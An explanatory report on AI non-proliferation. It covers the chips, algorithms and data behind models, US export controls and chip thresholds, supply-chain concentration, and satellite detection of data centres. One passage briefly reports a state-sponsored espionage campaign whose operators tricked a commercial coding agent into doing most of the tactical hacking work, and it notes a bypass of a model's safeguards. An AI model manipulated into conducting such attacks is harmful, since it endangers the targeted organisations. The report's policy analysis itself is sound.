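# Non-proliferation of AI: controlling chips, algorithms and data

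## What would a non-proliferation regime for AI try to contain?

Non-proliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous technology from spreading beyond those who already have it. Governments have tried this longest with nuclear weapons and have similar arrangements for chemical and biological ones. Artificial intelligence is a recent candidate. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, who saw in such rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". In June 2026 the US government used the same body of law to decide who could use two finished AI models. Chips are physical objects, models are files, and the methods and data behind models are different from both, so anyone who wants to contain AI first has to decide which of these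 to contain.

### The AI triad and the trained model

The subject is usually divided into computing power, algorithms and data. This division comes from Ben Buchanan, who called the three the AI triad in a 2020 paper for policymakers, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He wrote, "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computing power, or compute, comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Algorithms are the methods and code developers use to design and train a system, including know-how they never publish. Data is whatever the system learns from, such as text, images, measurements and exercises.

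*Export Control Reform Implementation* (Buchanan, 2019), testimony to a US Senate committee, compares older software and machine learning to two ways of teaching a child. A parent can give exact instructions for a task, or show the child examples and let the child work out the rules. Programmers used to give computers exact instructions. The makers of a chess program, for example, would consult grandmasters and write their advice into the code. A machine learning system instead derives the rules from examples.

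Buchanan's example is GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of writing. They then designed an algorithm that guessed the next word of a passage using some 175 billion adjustable numbers. These numbers were random at first, so the guesses were worthless. The program compared each guess with the actual next word, adjusted the numbers slightly to give that word a higher score, and moved on to the next passage. Powerful computers repeated this for days. Afterwards, GPT-3 could write some text that 88 percent of readers found convincingly human.

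Training left OpenAI with a file holding the final values of those 175 billion numbers. These are the model weights, and they can spread separately from what was used to make them. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which is less than the text they came from and would fit on a portable drive. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the weights as essentially the "knowledge" of the model. Anyone who copies the file gets what the data, algorithm and compute produced without paying for any of them, and needs only some fairly standard code and enough chips to run the model.

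A model's weights change during training but stay fixed when someone runs the finished model (engineers call this inference). The computer then combines the weights with the user's question to produce an answer piece by piece. Developers measure training compute in operations, or single arithmetic steps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of that, but answering millions of people at once still takes many chips, so Belfield treats advanced chips as a requirement for large-scale use as well as for training.

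Running even one copy of a large model can take a lot of compute, and people who lack it can't use the weights even if they have them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download), has 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that people who have the compute can run such models independently of the developer.

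A country without a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can gain access to one by several routes. Its companies can buy chips and train their own. They can download or steal someone else's weights and run them on whatever chips they have. Or its people can use a foreign model over the internet, in which case neither chips nor weights cross the border and the provider can cut off access. Blocking one route leaves the others open. Compute, algorithms and data can also partly substitute for one another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that if governments control compute alone, progress will continue through better algorithms and data.

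### The working parts of a regime

A non-proliferation regime takes more than an export policy, in which one government refuses to sell something abroad. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) counts treaties, voluntary agreements, international organisations and the domestic laws of participating countries among the components of the nuclear regime. The basic functions of a non-proliferation regime are to limit who may have the technology, bind suppliers to common rules, let members check on one another, and give the states that go without the technology some reason to do so.

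The best-known part of a non-proliferation regime is the limit on recipients. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, give up making, holding and transferring chemical weapons. Rules among suppliers get less attention, and treaties often leave them vague. According to NTI's *Other Cooperative Activities*, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material without international safeguards but gives no further guidance on export controls, so some supplier states formed informal groups and drew up common lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Control Regimes* describes a similar body for chemical and biological materials, the Australia Group. Suppliers need such groups because a country that refuses a sale loses the money without preventing anything if its neighbour makes the sale instead.

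Verification means inspections, audits and record-keeping that let one member trust another's promise. Inducements can be generous or harsh. Congress used a harsh one in 1951, when it made American aid conditional on the recipient's compliance with US export controls. Belfield's proposal for AI chips would combine all four parts. Supplier states would sell advanced chips only to countries whose domestic AI regulation an international agency had certified, the agency would monitor compliance, and access to the chips would be the reward.

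Much less exists for AI. The American chip rules limit recipients, but China never agreed to them and gets nothing for complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the rules also depend on someone being able to check where a chip goes after its sale, notice a detour through a third country, and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing power. The rules don't provide any of these abilities.

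### Whose AI is the problem?

"Proliferation" covers two different worries. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Federation of American Scientists calls the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries horizontal proliferation, and the improvement of existing arsenals vertical proliferation. A rule against only horizontal proliferation does not limit what those already in the lead can build.

This distinction matters for AI because some of the people most afraid of the technology are afraid of what the leaders will build. Scher starts from a proposed international halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which would bind the United States and China before anyone else. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying such a halt, and only three are classed as non-proliferation, including keeping algorithms and data from spreading. These three would support the halt by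 leaving a secret project less to work with, but they could not replace it. An agreement can also pursue both aims. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one that would combine safe-development norms among members with restrictions on what reaches non-members.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) directs non-proliferation at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It proposes handling rival great powers by deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage the other's bid for AI dominance. This split has a good precedent in nuclear thinking. A terrorist group has no territory against which a state could threaten retaliation, so ordinary deterrence fails and states have to rely more on denying the group access to weapons.

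What a regime tries to contain also affects who might cooperate. China has as much reason as the United States to keep terrorists from getting a model that can help design a pathogen. The two could in principle jointly run a regime to prevent that, but not one meant to keep chips from China.

The things worth guarding also differ. Belfield expected frontier training to cost billions of dollars, which puts it beyond the means of any criminal gang. A gang would instead steal or download weights, or sign up for an AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore pair chip tracking with protection of weights and technical safeguards against misuse. States can also use models remotely. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Chip restrictions would not have stopped the campaign,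 because the operators used Anthropic's own commercial coding agent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that they tricked it into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

### How export control works

Most of what the United States has done about AI has been through export controls, a legal instrument governments already have for keeping technology from foreigners. An export control forbids sending an item abroad, or releasing it to certain people, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules for dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications.

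The US export control system is built around the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a classification number, a description and a reason for control, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a guide for members of Congress. The descriptions often include a technical threshold. Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under the numbers 3A090 and 4A090 if their performance exceeds set figures, so a slower chip may fall outside the controls. Exporters apply for a licence if the combination of item and destination requires one. The Bureau of Industry and Security then has nine days to act on the application or refer it to other departments, usually State, Defense or Energy, which have 30 days to recommend an answer. Disputes can go as far as the President.

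An applicant refused an export license may argue "foreign availability", meaning that buyers can readily get a comparable product from a non-American source, so the refusal costs the seller a sale without keeping buyers from getting the technology. This argument is clearly strong when a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a comparable model.

Because no list is complete, BIS also controls exports by buyer and by purpose. Its Entity List names organisations to which exporters may not send most American items without a licence, whether or not the items appear on the control list. End-use rules require a licence when an item is meant for certain purposes. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* gives the example of an exporter who knows that an item will help to make chemical or biological weapons and so needs a licence, however ordinary the item. Lawyers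 call these catch-all controls. The administration of George H. W. Bush built them up as the Soviet threat receded and attention turned to weapons of mass destruction. The knowledge requirement is their weak point for AI, because the seller of a general-purpose model seldom has much idea what a given customer will do with it.

Export controls can also cover knowledge shared within a country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* rules, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. BIS reviewed 1,320 applications for such licences in 2019, about 4 percent of all its applications, and Fergusson and colleagues report that some 44 percent concerned Chinese nationals. An AI laboratory with many foreign engineers could therefore need licences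 before sharing controlled technology or source code with its own staff.

The quickest tool is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells a named company that it now needs a licence for particular items, recipients or activities. BIS also sends milder letters, such as warnings about a suspicious customer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that recipients may treat those as suggestions, though ignoring them carries some risk, while an is-informed letter is binding. An is-informed letter can cover items that no list mentions, and BIS need not go through general rulemaking first. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, shortly before it published its general rule on China, and in June 2026 it used one to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed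 Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports the complaint that a letter binds the company that receives it but not its competitors.

All of this is the law of one country. The Wassenaar Arrangement maintains the nearest thing to a common list of dual-use goods. In the 1990s it replaced COCOM, a stricter Western committee that coordinated embargoes against the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members agree on the list and exchange information, but each licenses exports at its own discretion and none can block another's sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. Additions to the list need consensus, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto held up several in 2025. A growing number of states and the European Union then adopted the proposed controls on their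 own. The changes the chair highlighted that year covered items such as lasers, cameras and parachutes. AI models would fit awkwardly into the list's categories of "software" and "technology", which generally exclude anything in the public domain.

### Why governments want control

Export controls have served mixed purposes from the start. When Congress passed the first comprehensive peacetime export control law in 1949, its stated aims were to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security. Brockmann finds a similar mix in AI policy, where states want to reduce security risks, gain or keep a military advantage, and protect the competitiveness of their own AI industries.

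One rule can serve all of these aims at once, and the people who write it may disagree about which they have in mind. Other governments will want to know which aim they would be supporting by joining. Nearly every state gains if terrorists cannot get help from AI with a biological weapon. Preserving American military superiority appeals to America's allies and few others. Protecting the sales of American companies does not appeal even to the allies, some of whom have companies of their own.

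Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees. Dependent states have to judge the producers' motives from their actions. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic reportedly followed the discovery of a way around the safeguards on its models' hacking abilities, a security concern that many governments would share. But the Commerce Department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. If a government withholds a model because it can write working attack code, it should want Beijing to withhold its equivalent, which gives the two governments something to negotiate about. It has no such shared interest with its rivals if it is protecting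 market share.

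## Why are chips easier to control than data, algorithms and model weights?

To withhold AI, a government has to control something it can find, measure and keep from others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips fit this description far better than anything else that goes into a model. The paper has become the usual statement of this argument, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats its main points almost unchanged.

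The argument rests on four properties. Something is detectable if outsiders can notice that a person has it, excludable if its holder can stop others from using it, and quantifiable if one can measure how much of it somebody has. The fourth property, supply chain concentration, is high when only a few suppliers exist. Sastry and colleagues rate compute against data, algorithms, human talent and the trained model itself:

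| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Training data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model (weights) | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and some hold up better than others.

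### Finding and counting chips

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described an AI supercomputer as tens of thousands of chips drawing up to dozens of megawatts, in a building the size of several football fields. Such a site needs permits, a large power connection and heavy cooling equipment. The biggest sites are now much larger. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest, run by Amazon and Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

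Epoch AI has no right to inspect data centers, so its researchers learn of them from announcements, news and social media, then study satellite images and permits. They can estimate a building's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible outside it. If they know the number and type of chips, they instead multiply the number by the power each chip needs, which is more reliable. Epoch AI reckons that the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

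Satellite imagery also works in countries that would not welcome inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 170 megawatts of capacity and the computing power of some 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Because permits and company statements alone would be a poor basis for such comparisons, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one independent check on future AI agreements.

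Satellites can spot a data centre by its cooling towers, but they cannot find a dataset, training program or file of model weights stored on a drive. An inspector who finds a data centre still does not know which models run inside. Sastry and colleagues point out that, to reveal this, the owner would have to monitor and report its customers' activity, which raises privacy problems, and separate AI work from other work on the machines.

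Compute is fairly easy to measure. Chips come in whole numbers and have published specifications, such as operations per second, memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into a common unit by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million count as about 2.3 million. A treaty could set limits in a unit like this.

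Calling chips "easily measured" is a slight overstatement. Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, and in most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower. A regulator who could demand sales records would have more precise figures. Chips with the same rated specifications may also perform differently in practice.

Other inputs are harder than chips to measure meaningfully. One can count the words in a dataset, but its value for training depends on its content. The size of a weights file is a poor guide to what the model can do, because developers can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Sastry and colleagues note that citation counts and similar measures of talent favour older researchers and vary by field, and that civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may control people.

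### Excluding people from a file

Whoever holds a chip controls the cables that carry instructions to it and can simply unplug it. Hackers may break in and use somebody's chips for a while, but the owner can lock them out after discovering the break-in. A company that rents out chips can turn a customer away if it knows who the customer is.

Chips are also rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A chip can do only so many operations per second, so if a laboratory in Texas is using all of them, a laboratory in Shenzhen cannot use any. Files are not rival, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and the owner may not even notice the theft.

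Mistakes with chips are much easier to contain than mistakes with files. If a thousand chips go to the wrong buyer, that buyer has only those thousand chips, but if a file goes to the wrong person, no one can tell how many people will have it a week later. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem", a phrase they take from earlier work. Once people have downloaded a paper or a program, they can pass it on at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

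Patents, copyright, contracts and criminal law are meant to limit copying, but they work poorly across borders and mostly restrain people who obey the law. A country that restricts its own researchers may therefore hold back only them. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Sastry and colleagues rate data and trained models as moderately excludable because an owner can keep them private, but this depends on the owner wanting to. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese company, put its flagship model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Neither Moonshot nor any government can now decide who has it.

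### The supply chain

Making an advanced AI chip takes several steps, and at most of them a buyer has very few firms to choose from.

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, made them, and that the technology had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some engineers think older methods could also produce high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently.

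Foundries are factories that make chips designed by other companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC earned a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips, including those for televisions and laptops. TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is higher, at about 90 percent according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

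TSMC's nearest competitors are far behind. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, gives Samsung 5.9 percent of the foundry market and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. SMIC's revenue had grown by a fifth in one quarter, but the growth came from consumer electronics, networking, the supporting chips that surround AI processors and a shortage of memory, so it is weak evidence about whether SMIC can make the processors themselves.

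A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close beside it to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make almost all of it. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung raised its share of revenue to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* puts SK hynix at 50 percent and the American company Micron at 18 (the shares are rounded). Samsung may since have taken the lead, as *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein of $8.7 billion in third-quarter sales for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Which of the two is ahead hardly matters to a government that wants to control supply, because both are South Korean.

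Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors suggests. Sastry and colleagues put that share at over 90 percent in 2024, but their figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* includes them and measures computing capacity instead of money. It found that Nvidia shipped about 65.5 percent of the total from five large designers in the last quarter of 2025. Google had around 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and Huawei 3 percent. A government that could restrict only Nvidia would therefore miss about a third of the capacity. Controlling the foundry would work better, because most of these designers depend on the same one.

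Most of the finished chips also end up with a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Having few suppliers makes chips easier to control partly because new ones cannot quickly enter the market. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, reports that SK hynix's quarterly revenue rose 328 percent in a year and that its operating margin reached 80 percent. Even with profits this high to attract them, competitors would need years to build a memory factory and longer to develop the skill to run it. SK hynix's customers have responded by signing fourteen long-term agreements so far, and a buyer whom the existing suppliers refuse has few alternatives.

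Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. The chip industry is concentrated today, but a government that uses this to deny chips to a rival gives the rival a strong reason to end that concentration.

This supply chain suits a non-proliferation regime because it involves few governments. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together stop most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips, whereas no comparable group could stop the supply of text, because everyone who writes adds to it.

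Chips are easier to control partly because the knowledge needed to make them is hard to acquire, not only because they are physical. Silicon is common, and plenty of governments could afford a factory, but they lack the know-how that thousands of engineers at ASML, TSMC and their suppliers have built up over decades, which nobody can download. This knowledge has proved fairly easy to keep from others, which weakens any simple rule that objects can be controlled and information cannot.

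### A file and a cluster compared

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a line carrying 10 gigabits a second could transfer in about 37 minutes. The actual file is smaller because Moonshot stores most of the weights in about half a byte each. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes on the same line.

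The hardware needed to train such a model is much harder to move. Sastry and colleagues use the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s. With eight chips per machine, it would have 2,500 machines drawing 10.2 kilowatts each, or more than 25 megawatts in total, excluding networking, storage and cooling. The New Carlisle site has about forty times that much power capacity. The much smaller Horinger site cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

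Such a data center also takes a long time to build, and the site is in plain view throughout. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power at between 1 and 3.6 years, though the one-year figure relies on the developer's own projection. Epoch AI allows about 150 days between finishing the roof and having a working computer, while technicians install racks and connect the network.

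Chip controls are a much better obstacle to training a frontier model than to running one that somebody else has trained, because a person who has the weights does not need the cluster that produced them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for running Kimi K3. If these were H100s, they would fit in eight machines and draw about 82 kilowatts, as much as several dozen American homes use. A setup of this size would be enough for a small group with a narrow purpose.

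### Small clusters and guarded files

The claim that compute is detectable is weakest for small groups of chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. That is impressive for outsiders, but it leaves more than half unaccounted for. Epoch AI says that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount.

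Even the 44 percent figure does not show what would happen under a treaty. Epoch AI finds sites largely through owners' announcements and news reports, and a government breaking an agreement would not announce its sites. Sastry and colleagues mention underground halls and space inside other industrial plants as possible hiding places, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. They add that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many data centres.

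A satellite search that reliably found every site above 100 megawatts could still miss the training of a model like GPT-4. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 20,000 H100s perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In about a month, they would perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield attributes to GPT-4, using roughly 25 megawatts plus cooling.

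Chip controls would be less likely to miss the training of a current frontier model than that of a smaller one. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a hidden cluster that stayed the same size would fall behind the largest site by a factor of ten in two years. How much this matters depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

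When controls fail, chips are easier to recover than files. Customs officers who seize a smuggled shipment leave the buyer with nothing, while police who seize a stolen file may leave any number of copies behind. This advantage shrinks once the chips are running in a country that will not return them. Even then, chips, unlike files, wear out after some years and have to be replaced, which gives suppliers another chance to refuse the buyer.

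Leaked models go out of date quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro little more than three months after it published the weights of Kimi K3. Last year's weights may soon be of little use to a company or an army trying to keep up with a rival. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as helpful after a better model comes out. Because a leak can't be undone, it is a bigger problem for controls aimed at terrorists than for controls aimed at a competing great power.

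However, the low excludability of algorithms applies mainly to published ones. Sastry and colleagues expected frontier developers to become more secretive, and noted that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. Developers also never write down some of what they know, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. A rival can hire the people who know these things, but can't copy their knowledge in minutes as it could a file.

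Because the file is so large, developers can also make weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave their networks. At 100 megabits per second, the 2.8-terabyte file would take 62 hours to send out, which gives security staff some time to notice. Such limits do not stop an insider with a portable drive, and Sastry and colleagues expected both hackers and insiders to try to steal weights.

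Only a few dozen organisations work at the frontier, which is why the bottom row of the table has a high rating for concentration. This helps somewhat, because a government could plausibly set security rules for the organisations on its territory. But the rules would keep a dangerous ability from spreading only until a developer elsewhere published a model with the same ability.

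## How do export controls on AI chips work, and where do they leak?

BIS sorts AI chips by speed rather than purpose, because the same processor can train a chatbot or help design a warhead.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply–accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

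A multiply–accumulate step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is most of what an AI chip does. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it works on. Most chips can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two results comparable. If TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest value.

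Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, can perform 148 trillion a second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the threshold.

BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this second test, a designer could replace one forbidden processor with several small ones that each stay under 4,800. The H100 and the H20 both measure about 814 square millimetres, so their densities are roughly 19.4 and 2.9. Control number 3A090 covers processors that meet any row of this table:

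| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H20 falls outside every row, in one case by only 32 points of TPP. Another category, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. In practice, it restricts most memory built to standards later than HBM2, but not HBM2 itself.

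### Chips designed to fall below the line

The first rule, in October 2022, was looser because it covered a chip only if its TPP reached 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The second condition made some sense, because thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so Nvidia released the A800 and H800 for China, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips with slower links. The H800 kept the H100's full speed at AI arithmetic, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s for the models that made it famous.

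The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to respond with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which amended the October 2022 rule. It dropped the link-speed test and added the density test, bringing the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

A company that designs a chip to fall just below a threshold is obeying the law, but this defeats the law's purpose only if the threshold measures the wrong thing. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that TPP ignores a processor's memory size and speed. Both matter a lot for running a finished model, because the chip has to fetch the weights repeatedly as it produces an answer. The H20 is a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is fairly good for running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to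 sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below every threshold. Three months later it agreed to grant the licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025, the strictest controls applied to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and exports to some countries that might pass chips on to them also needed a licence. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

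The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under arms embargoes, and Macau, could expect a refusal. Every other country had a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At 15,824 TPP each, that is about 50,000 H100s, less computing power than the single Chinese data centre at Horinger has. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year did not count towards the cap, and companies that met American security standards could apply for more. The rule also controlled model weights for the first time.

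The middle tier included most of the world's countries, among them Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Brazil. Unlike a cap on China, a cap on Poland implies that the United States does not trust an ally to keep its chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), recalls protests from industry and from US partners. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters would have had to comply with most of the changes from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

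The replacement took eighteen months, and meanwhile companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. One doubt concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS settled it on 31 May 2026 with guidance that *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises. Sellers had needed a licence to supply such subsidiaries since November 2023, wherever they were, and still did. ("D:5" is the BIS label for the group of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.)

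### The United States reopens sales to China

The biggest reversal came in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law. BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China and Macau, but it would now judge them case by case if the chips had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, were already on sale in the United States and met several other conditions.

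The thresholds have not changed. The H200 is still a controlled chip at more than three times the limit, but BIS may now approve its sale. The strictness of the controls therefore depends on BIS's decisions on applications as well as on the list.

Del Sozzo and colleagues use the theoretical peak performance of single chips to calculate how much the change matters. Nvidia's B300, the fastest processor in their data, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200. Its advantage in TPP per dollar falls from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. A buyer with enough money and electricity can make up a factor of 3.5 by using more chips, but a factor of 23.6 is much harder to make up.

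The 25 percent fee also makes it harder for the US government to explain what the controls are for, because a payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger that an H200 in China poses to American security.

### Why the controls depend on allies

American companies design most AI chips, but they make few of the most advanced ones at home. The foreign direct product rule therefore lets the US government apply export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American machines, so BIS can require a licence for a chip made there even if it never enters the United States.

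The United States claims authority over some foreign factories, but its officials cannot search a warehouse in Hsinchu or compel a Korean company to open its books without help from the local government. The legal claim is also weaker for equipment with little American content. If American toolmakers alone stopped selling to China, Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands could take the orders.

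The allies have therefore passed their own controls. The Netherlands has never licensed ASML to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 it extended its controls to some of the older type. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its licence list the same year. The United States followed in December 2024 with two rules that the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) describes as aimed at China's ability to make advanced semiconductors. One of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended American authority over foreign-made equipment. BIS exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. BIS also placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, which mattered most to SK hynix and Samsung.

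Any one of these four allies could leave a large gap in the controls, because the industry is so concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Even a supplier willing to comply can be deceived about its customers. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed in January with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless BIS has approved its designer or the companies can show otherwise in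 one of a few permitted ways. In April 2026, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline for applying for approval to the end of the year.

### Diversion through third countries

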